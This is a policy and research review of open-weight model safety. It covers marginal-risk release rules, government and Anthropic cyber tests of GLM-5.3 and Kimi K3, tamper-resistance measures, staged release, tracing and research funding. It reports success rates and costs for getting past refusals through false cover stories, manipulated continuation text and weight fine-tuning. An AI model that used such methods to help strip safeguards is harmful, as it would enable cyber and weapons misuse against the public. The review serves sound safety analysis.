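
### When small steps add up

Marginal risk is an awkward basis for a release decision because every release changes what the next one is compared with.

Let R₀ be the worst-case ability of the best open model today, and let R₁, R₂ and so on be the worst-case abilities of later models, each of which becomes the new best. The marginal steps add up to the whole increase:

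(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

Suppose today's best model scores 50, a score of 80 would be dangerous, and developers agree to release only models that score at most 5 points above the best existing one. If each release adds 4 points, the eighth would score 82 without anyone breaking the rule. Measurement error makes this worse, because some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error of several points, so a developer could honestly report no clear difference at each release.

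Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider absolute risk. A developer could compare its model with a fixed level of ability, such as OpenAI's High level, or with the open models available on a fixed date. Neither baseline would change if a competitor released a stronger model.

An absolute limit is hard for one company to keep. Once a competitor has released a model above the limit, other developers can argue that releasing a similar one adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing models already pose. The least cautious developer then sets the limit for the whole industry. The first release above the limit therefore deserves far more scrutiny than later ones, and a test that reports only marginal risk could miss it.

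Test scores also don't measure everything a release adds. A model with the same score as its rivals might be easier to fine-tune, cheaper to run or less prone to hallucination, and Wallace and colleagues accept that any of these could matter to an attacker.

### Open models in 2026

The gpt-oss conclusion was about one model at one time. It has probably held up for that model, because anyone who wants an unguarded model for hacking now has much stronger options. But the same reasoning would not justify releasing the leading open models of 2026.

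The clearest change is in hacking. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot AI planned to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it and setting off alarms had no consequences.

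A year earlier, in OpenAI's 2025 study, no model could finish even the easier simulated networks unaided, although the networks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable. Weaknesses in working as an agent held gpt-oss back, and developers have strong commercial reasons to fix them. Ordinary progress can therefore make a worst-case estimate out of date, even without any advance in hacking research.

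The same institutes' results also show how unevenly capability can rise from one release to the next. On ExploitBench, a test built on 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.2 scored 24% and Kimi K3 scored 32%. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that CAISI then measured 61.1% for GLM-5.3, whose weights came out about ten weeks after GLM-5.2's. That score counts the best of three attempts, so the scoring may not have been identical, but a 29-point lead over Kimi K3 is hard to call marginal.

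In biology, the 2025 conclusion depended on open models staying below the High level. OpenAI had already treated one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in July 2025. CAISI later judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released five months after ChatGPT Agent. Open models are therefore probably more capable in general than a system that OpenAI treated as High. General ability is an imperfect guide to ability in biology, though it predicted gpt-oss's biology results fairly well. A developer about to release a leading open model should now assume that the model could be above the High level until a test shows otherwise.

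Outside evaluators can't easily run such a test, because they would need the weights before release or at least a way to fine-tune the model. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their hacking tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted.

### Anthropic's assessment of GLM-5.3

Anthropic ran part of a malicious fine-tuning test on a competitor's model, GLM-5.3, in September 2026, after the weights were public. Fasano and colleagues measured how well the model could build exploits and how easily someone could get past its refusals. They concluded that its "lax safeguards" significantly increase the hacking ability available to malicious actors.

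Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. On 100 tasks based on flaws in open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance.

Anthropic's researchers also tried the models on more realistic work. One researcher had GLM-5.3 attack a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack. That run took 20 minutes of human attention and would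 have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

The team tested three ways around the refusals, 50 times each, in a simulated setting. A false cover story worked 64% of the time, manipulating the text that the model was continuing worked 92% of the time, and altering the weights worked every time. Fasano and colleagues say these attacks did not succeed against Claude with its safeguards on. But Vonk explains that only the cover story could be tried on Claude, because Anthropic's API doesn't allow the second method and the third requires weights that nobody outside the company has. The comparison therefore mostly reflects the difference in access, and doesn't show that Claude's refusals would last any longer if its weights were public.

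Altering the weights of GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters, took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400. Refusals of clearly harmful requests fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, and the model did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimated that a team experienced in the process would need only about 600 hours, or $1,200. The model's size therefore gave its refusals very little protection.

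This experiment covered the first part of OpenAI's method, the removal of refusals. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had already trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by practising in controlled environments, so further training in hacking might have added less than usual. An attacker doesn't have to pay to train a dangerous ability that the developer has already built into a product for legitimate customers.

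Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Vonk notes that the report ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. This commercial interest is a better reason to question Anthropic's policy conclusions than its test scores, which other testers broadly support. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far and put it about four months behind the best American models. This fits Anthropic's result, since Mythos Preview was already about four months old when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute rated the model's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according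 to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai opposes letting only a few companies control such tools, and argued that open-source software developers and small security teams should have advanced cyber-defence tools too. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as wanting more open American models, and Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute as seeing open models mainly as a way to prevent a concentration of power. Nvidia's business also benefits when more people run their own models, so both sides have commercial interests.

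Fasano and colleagues report that Mythos Preview helped selected defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Small teams without access to Mythos Preview presumably gained the most from the release of GLM-5.3. A worst-case estimate doesn't measure these defensive benefits, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether a release is worthwhile.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it. Z.ai also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Anthropic's description of GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards" is unfair to Z.ai in this respect, but it is fairly accurate when the attacker holds the weights, since none of these measures is hard to remove.

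Two weeks would have been long enough to find this out, because 2,200 hours of processor time takes about a day and a half on 64 processors. Any developer that can train a model of this size has the resources to remove its refusals and repeat the hacking tests before deciding whether to release it.

### Which measure a release decision needs

Researchers measure resistance to tampering in training steps, tokens, dollars or hours of expert work. These measures answer different questions.

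| Measure | What can change it when the safeguard stays the same | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Amount of data per step, training settings, scaling of the weights | Comparing defences on one model |
| Tokens | Quality of the data, how much ability the attacker wants | Judging safeguards that depend on missing knowledge |
| Dollars | Hardware prices, the attacker's experience | Deciding who could afford to remove a safeguard |
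| Expert hours | Skill, published code, help from AI agents | Judging attackers who have money but lack skill |

The number of training steps is the least useful measure of an attack for a release decision, because a long attack can still be cheap. A company's board or a government can learn little from a token count unless it also knows how hard the text is to obtain.

Dollars allow comparisons between models and between attackers. A full estimate would be

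C = pG + wE + D

where G is processor hours at price p, E is expert hours at wage w, and D is the cost of the data. Anthropic's $4,400 is only the first term, with p at $2. If the work also took 80 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, labour would add $8,000 and the total would be $12,400. Published removal costs that count only computing can therefore be much too low for a first attempt.

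Expert hours deserve a separate figure because some attackers can't simply buy them. A group planning a biological attack takes a serious risk whenever it hires someone, so a shortage of skill may stop it even if it has enough money. In the GLM-5.3 estimates, experience cut the computing needed by nearly three-quarters.

The cost of removing a safeguard doesn't measure what an attacker gains. A $1,200 removal matters a great deal if the altered model can break into corporate networks, but hardly at all if it can only write insults. Developers deciding whether to release a model therefore need to estimate A(m, B), the dangerous ability that someone holding model m can get with a total budget of B. They could report it at perhaps $0, $10,000 and $1 million, with the expert hours needed at each level. They should leave out attacks that ruin the model's general ability, as TamperBench did, and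 repeat the tests on rival open models with the same budgets.

A developer should test the largest budget for malicious training first. If $1 million of such training still leaves the model well below a dangerous level, the model's safeguards matter little to the release decision. If it doesn't, tests with smaller budgets show how many more people could reach that level. But for abilities that many people want, such as hacking, a high cost of removing safeguards should count for little, because one person with the altered weights can share them with everyone else.

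## How do research agendas choose among these problems?

Published research agendas use very different rules to choose which weaknesses of open-weight models to work on. Some include only problems specific to open weights. Others start from the most serious harms, or from the kinds of experiment that give reliable results.

### Sixteen problems specific to open weights

The survey by Casper and colleagues sorts its sixteen open problems into five groups, which follow a model from training to use after release.

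| Group | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | 3 | Can a model infer dangerous abilities from harmless documents? |
| Tamper-resistant training and unlearning | 3 | Can a safeguard stop a model from using dangerous information that it looks up? |
| Tests of altered models | 4 | Which attacks must a tester try, and which are redundant? |
| Staged release | 3 | Can a developer keep part of a model private without attackers reconstructing it? |
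| Tracing models | 3 | Can a watermark survive fine-tuning and compression? |

To qualify, a safeguard must use machine learning methods, apply to open-weight releases and not be trivial to disable. These criteria exclude prompt and output filters, ordinary refusal training and tests that only send prompts to a model. They also exclude non-technical measures such as licences, incident reporting and identity checks on customers.

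The rule is a sensible way to find neglected problems, because closed developers already have good reasons to improve filters. But it's a poor guide to importance, and Casper and colleagues say they don't intend it as one. For example, the list leaves out filters, which are among the most useful protections for an honest company that deploys an open model, but includes running a model on encrypted data, which Casper and colleagues expect to be useful only in niche cases.

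### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model step by step and looks for problems before deciding whether to publish the weights. In an early precedent, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 over fears of misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

Murati, then at OpenAI, now runs Thinking Machines, which released the weights of its Inkling models in 2026. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes widening access to more capable models in stages. Selected defenders could first query the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it on the company's servers, and vetted safety researchers could study its internals. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. The company might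 stop at any stage without releasing the weights.

A trial period before the weights are released gives defenders time to prepare, and the developer can still withdraw the model if something goes wrong. But monitoring only detects people who misuse the model during that period. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer at this stage would usually let customers fine-tune on whatever data they like, so malicious users would have little reason to disguise their activity. That seems optimistic, because an attacker who expects the weights to come out in two months can wait. A trial period with no detected misuse is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

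The stages also have to be short, because a rival may release a similar model in the meantime. Thinking Machines accepts this, but it has not yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or stopping. The company sells hosted fine-tuning through a service called Tinker, so a plan with a long period of hosted fine-tuning would suit its business.

Casper and colleagues discuss more technical ways to give partial access. A developer could publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own server. The user's computer would have to contact the server for every piece of text the model produced, which is slow. Attackers can also reconstruct the withheld layers of small models, and nobody knows how quickly this gets harder as models grow. A developer could also lock a model to approved hardware, but many smaller developers couldn't afford to. A third option, computing on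 encrypted data, currently works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than GLM-5.3 has.

None of these partial releases is open-weight in the usual sense. Casper and colleagues treat them as temporary steps, while Özcan and colleagues would keep some powerful models at an intermediate stage, where only approved researchers could download them. They compare this to UK Biobank, which shares medical data with vetted scientists. The comparison is imperfect because a single leak would make the model available to everyone, as happened with Meta's first Llama model in 2023.

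### Tracing models after release

Tracing methods help people work out where a model came from and what has happened to it since. A developer can watermark the weights with a hidden pattern or behaviour that identifies the model. Researchers can also compare the weights of two models to test whether one descends from the other. A third method, proof of training, uses cryptography to show that a developer trained a model in a particular way, for example without a certain kind of data.

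Comparing model weights would improve the evidence on misuse. Counts of models without safeguards currently depend on the labels that uploaders choose, but researchers could identify an altered copy of GLM-5.3 from its weights, whatever its uploader called it. A host that had removed a harmful model could also compare weights to look for copies under other names.

Current methods can't yet reliably trace modified models to their origins. Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model can make watermarks undetectable. Charting the ancestry of every model on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may arrive each day. Comparing each upload only with the most popular original models would need far fewer comparisons and would probably catch most casual alterations. It would miss new models trained to imitate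 old ones, and might miss models whose uploaders had deliberately hidden their origins.

Proof of training would be especially useful for data filtering, because outsiders could check a developer's claims without seeing the data. But producing such a proof for a large model still takes far too much computation.

AISI compares tracing to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though criminals can wear gloves. It expects the main obstacle to be getting model-hosting sites to adopt the methods. Tracing can't stop someone from using a model on a private computer, so it is mostly useful for helping researchers and hosts see what is happening.

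### What developers report doing

Casper and colleagues also checked what developers say about these five groups of safeguards. They took the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads that had released a language model in 2025, and read the technical documents for each one's most popular model.

Six of the ten developers mentioned choosing training data for safety. Alibaba and Google each gave it one to three sentences, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft each gave it a paragraph, and IBM gave it a full section. Some of these passages covered data for later safety training rather than pretraining. None of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing. Only OpenAI reported testing an altered version of its model.

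The documents for image and video models contained even less. Casper and colleagues looked at six models that people commonly use for deepfakes, and only the documents for FLUX and Wan mentioned choosing data for safety. This is worrying because image and video models have the clearest record of harm.

These figures cover only the safeguards that developers report, and developers may use others without mentioning them. The figures also exclude the separate filters that Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published. But a company that had made its model hard to tamper with would have strong reason to say so, which suggests that few, if any, had succeeded.

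Thinking Machines has since trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found them no more dangerous than existing open models. Its account mentions removing refusals but no further training in biology or hacking, so the test seems to have covered only the first half of what OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### Which robustness papers are worth writing?

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), Rando argues that jailbreak research has come to resemble the competition for slightly higher scores on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Many papers report that a small change to a known attack makes it succeed 5% more often. The change may be another fictional scenario or another code for disguising a request, although both kinds of attack are already known to work.

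Rando compares jailbreak research with research on buffer overflows, a common software flaw in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold. After the best-known early paper on exploiting them, the important work introduced fundamentally new kinds of attack or defence rather than minor variations. Rando thinks a worthwhile jailbreak paper should break a defence that people believe to be robust, find a new kind of vulnerability or study a new kind of system. Papers on defences should also meet a high standard, because many earlier defences for image classifiers failed.

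A later version on ICLR Blogposts, a site run by a machine-learning conference, includes replies from colleagues. One is that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work, so reviewers should help. Rando agrees but still thinks self-criticism is useful. Another is that incremental papers train people and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando mostly accepts this but would prefer newcomers to learn on more promising problems.

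The last reply is that AI systems are getting harder to jailbreak. Rando attributes most of this to the extra components around closed models and says worst-case robustness remains unsolved. If Rando is right, this progress does little for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can discard those components.

Rando's advice needs adjusting for tampering, where a known attack can matter more if it becomes cheaper. We may learn nothing new from a jailbreak that works 5% more often, but if a familiar fine-tuning attack becomes ten times cheaper, the estimate of who can remove a safeguard changes. Qi and colleagues mostly used known kinds of attack against TAR and RepNoise, but their results were among the most useful in the field.

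Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, are more concerned with measurement. They define the worst case for an input x as

δ*(x) = max over x̃ in C(x) of d(f(x), f(x̃))

Here f is the model, C(x) is the set of altered inputs the attacker may use, and d measures how much the output changes. A successful attack shows that the worst case is at least as bad as the change it caused. A proof of robustness can put an upper limit on the worst case, but such proofs don't yet scale to large language models.

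With image classifiers, d can record whether the label changed. With language models, someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful, and people disagree about that. Many studies use another AI model as the judge, so changing the judge can change the result.

Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to study smaller problems with clear answers. For example, a developer could train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input. An attack succeeds if the model reveals the key, so researchers don't need a judge, and they know in advance that success is possible. Schwinn and colleagues also recommend testing one kind of harm at a time, using open models that won't change between studies, and comparing methods on public leaderboards.

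Simplified tests can miss real dangers. For example, people discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense could jailbreak many leading models, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. Tests of a single model also leave out the filters and monitoring that real systems have. This omission matters much less for open weights, since a malicious user who has the weights faces only the model.

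Another objection is that models improve so quickly that results on small open ones may soon be obsolete. This is a serious problem for research on tampering, because nearly all defences against it have been tested on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Still, simple experiments have worked well. Nikolić and colleagues used school mathematics to measure the damage from jailbreaks, and Rathi and Radford used medicine to study filtering. The next step is to repeat such experiments on larger models.

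### What governments and funders choose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says its research agenda concentrates on the most serious emerging risks, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and criminal misuse. In 2025, its safeguards team rated a range of techniques for open models, placing choosing training data (to reduce risk) and audits with full access to the model (to measure it) near the top. AISI describes the ratings as its researchers' best guesses. It also helped run the Deep Ignorance study, which is good evidence for filtering training data, but its involvement may incline it somewhat to favour that approach.

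Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, lists 21 research areas in its *TAIS RFP* (2025) and marks its favourites with a star. One starred area covers jailbreaks, but the funder says it cares more about models that misbehave without anyone intending it than about deliberate attacks.

The funder lists unlearning without a star and sets a strict test for it. Testers get the model's weights and some of the facts the developer tried to remove, and they try to recover the rest by any means. The funder's stated concern is theft of a closed model's weights, but a thief has the same access as anyone who downloads an open model, so developers of closed models also have a reason to pay for this research.

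Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* is the call for proposals that fits open weights most closely, and it comes from a developer. It offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits per project. Topics include finding hazardous training data, making safeguards resist tampering and estimating how a model's worst-case risk grows with an attacker's time and data. Another is whether fine-tuning can improve defensive skills, such as detecting attacks, more than offensive ones. According to Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants*, the company will judge proposals partly on whether their tests measure what they are meant to and whether others can easily reproduce them, much as Schwinn and colleagues would want.

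Credits for a fine-tuning service work well for testing safeguards, but they presumably can't pay for pretraining a model from scratch, which Deep Ignorance required. Funding research with these credits could therefore steer researchers away from the most promising kind of safeguard, which is built in during pretraining.

The US government funds robustness research because it considers the field neglected. *AI Forge* (2026), from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, says that many AI problems important to national security remain underexplored because they have no immediate commercial use. It names adversarial robustness as one of the programme's three priorities, alongside interpretability (understanding what happens inside models) and control. The robustness category is broad enough to include much work unrelated to open weights.

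Other calls only partly overlap with the problem. The U.S. Department of State's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models* (2026) seeks safeguards against misuse of molecular AI models. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, gives top priority to the problem of misaligned goals in advanced AI, according to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*. Coefficient Giving awarded two Oxford researchers $371,000 to improve a form of latent adversarial training, mainly as a defence against manipulative prompts, according to the University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant*.

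### How good are these reasons?

The severity of a problem is a good reason to worry about it, but to justify a particular project, the work also has to change what an attacker can do. For example, a pandemic could kill millions of people, but a safeguard that a capable group can remove in an afternoon would barely reduce that risk.

Agendas that start from the severity of a harm can give too little weight to its likelihood, as the shortage of work on abuse imagery suggests. A funder could reasonably put biological weapons first, but it should consider how likely the harm is and how much the research would help, as well as how severe the harm could be.

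Neglect is a reason to choose a problem because researchers usually learn more from the first few good studies of a question than from the hundredth. But they sometimes neglect a problem because they have good reason to think it's hopeless. Neglect is a stronger reason when an inexpensive experiment could answer an open question, such as testing models trained on filtered data when they have access to search tools.

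Researchers who prioritise tractable problems have reason to choose data filtering and tests of altered models, where there has already been progress. They can also end up choosing easy problems that don't matter. Schwinn and colleagues' secret-key test would give clear results, but a model that protected its key might still be easy to retrain for hacking. Researchers would have to show that success on the simple task predicts success on the real one.

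### Would the money do more outside the model?

Some of the best protections against misuse, such as software patches and the screening of DNA orders, are separate from the model. They help whichever AI system the attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none. They also don't need the developer's cooperation or make the model worse.

Some funders already support this approach. ARIA, a British government research agency, is spending £59 million on a programme that aims to use AI to check critical systems mathematically for flaws. Its 2026 call offers each defensive team £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. My Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists societal resilience as one of the four priorities of AISI's fund.

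The usual argument for imperfect safeguards is that their benefits accumulate. Casper and colleagues argue that each safeguard contributes something and that several together can greatly improve risk management. Özcan and colleagues say that preparing society for misuse should reinforce efforts to govern AI, not replace them.

Suppose outside defences stop a share b of attacks and a safeguard in the model stops a share a, independently. The share that still succeeds is

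(1 − a)(1 − b)

If other defenses stop 80% of attacks, 20% succeed. Adding a safeguard that stops 30% of the remaining attacks lowers this to 14%. But if the same money could improve the other defenses so that they stop 90%, only 10% would succeed, and that would be the better investment. The argument for layering defenses shows that a safeguard has some value, but it doesn't show that adding one is the best use of the money.

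The formula probably also overstates how much the safeguard helps, because the two defences aren't independent. People skilled enough to get past DNA screening are more likely than most to be able to remove a safeguard, or to know someone who can.

The case for defences outside the model is strong for hacking, where people can repair the flaws, and fairly strong for biology. It is much weaker for abuse imagery, because the crime is complete once the model produces the image and no equivalent repair would protect the victim. Machine-learning researchers also can't easily switch to running a DNA-screening company, so a funder that has already hired them may get more from work on models.

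Staged release can connect the two approaches, because defenders can use early access to prepare. Thinking Machines goes further, arguing that every new outside defence makes it possible to openly release models that were previously too risky. If so, companies that want to publish powerful models should be willing to help pay for those defences.

### Developers who don't adopt safeguards

A safeguard that works in the laboratory has no effect unless developers use it. Casper and colleagues say that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards. The developer bears the drawbacks, which may include a model that is less capable or harder for customers to fine-tune, while most of the benefit goes to strangers who might otherwise be harmed. The work is also risky for researchers, because even a successful safeguard will resist only so much tampering.

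Özcan and colleagues point out that companies sometimes release open models to win users or increase demand for their other products. Such a company has a good commercial reason to avoid anything that makes its model harder to adapt. Some major open developers also discourage outside testing, with legal terms or technical obstacles that hinder good-faith safety research.

Developers have some reason to add safeguards, since a serious incident could lead to public backlash or regulation. They are much more likely to adopt cheap safeguards with few side effects, such as data filtering, than methods like TAR. Researchers who want companies to use their work should carefully measure a safeguard's expense and side effects for the developer and treat them as a central result.

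Even wide adoption of a safeguard may not be enough, because an attacker can choose a model without it. If each of n leading developers independently adopts the safeguard with probability q, the chance that all of them do is qⁿ. With q at 90%, that is 59% for five developers and 35% for ten. Real decisions aren't independent, since a law or a shared standard could lead several companies to adopt the safeguard at once, and competition could discourage them from adopting it.

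Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make biological or similar weapons. DeepSeek's open model R1, which had minimal constraints on its use, then outperformed Opus 4 on a general index of ability. The index doesn't measure help with weapons, so R1 may not have been equally dangerous. But one company's caution couldn't keep that general level of ability out of open models.

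One developer's refusal to add safeguards matters most when its models are near the frontier. If they are a year behind, safeguards on the leading models still deny attackers the newest abilities for that year. If they are level with the leading models, those safeguards protect very little against someone who holds the weights and wants to misuse them, although they may still help honest deployers.

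Some research is useful even without universal adoption. Outside evaluators can test an altered model once its weights are public, and a host can trace models without their developers' help. Better filters protect each company that installs them. Tamper-resistant training and data filtering depend much more on what every leading developer does, because attackers could avoid a protected model by downloading one without the same safeguards. Funders who support these methods should therefore also support work on shared release standards.
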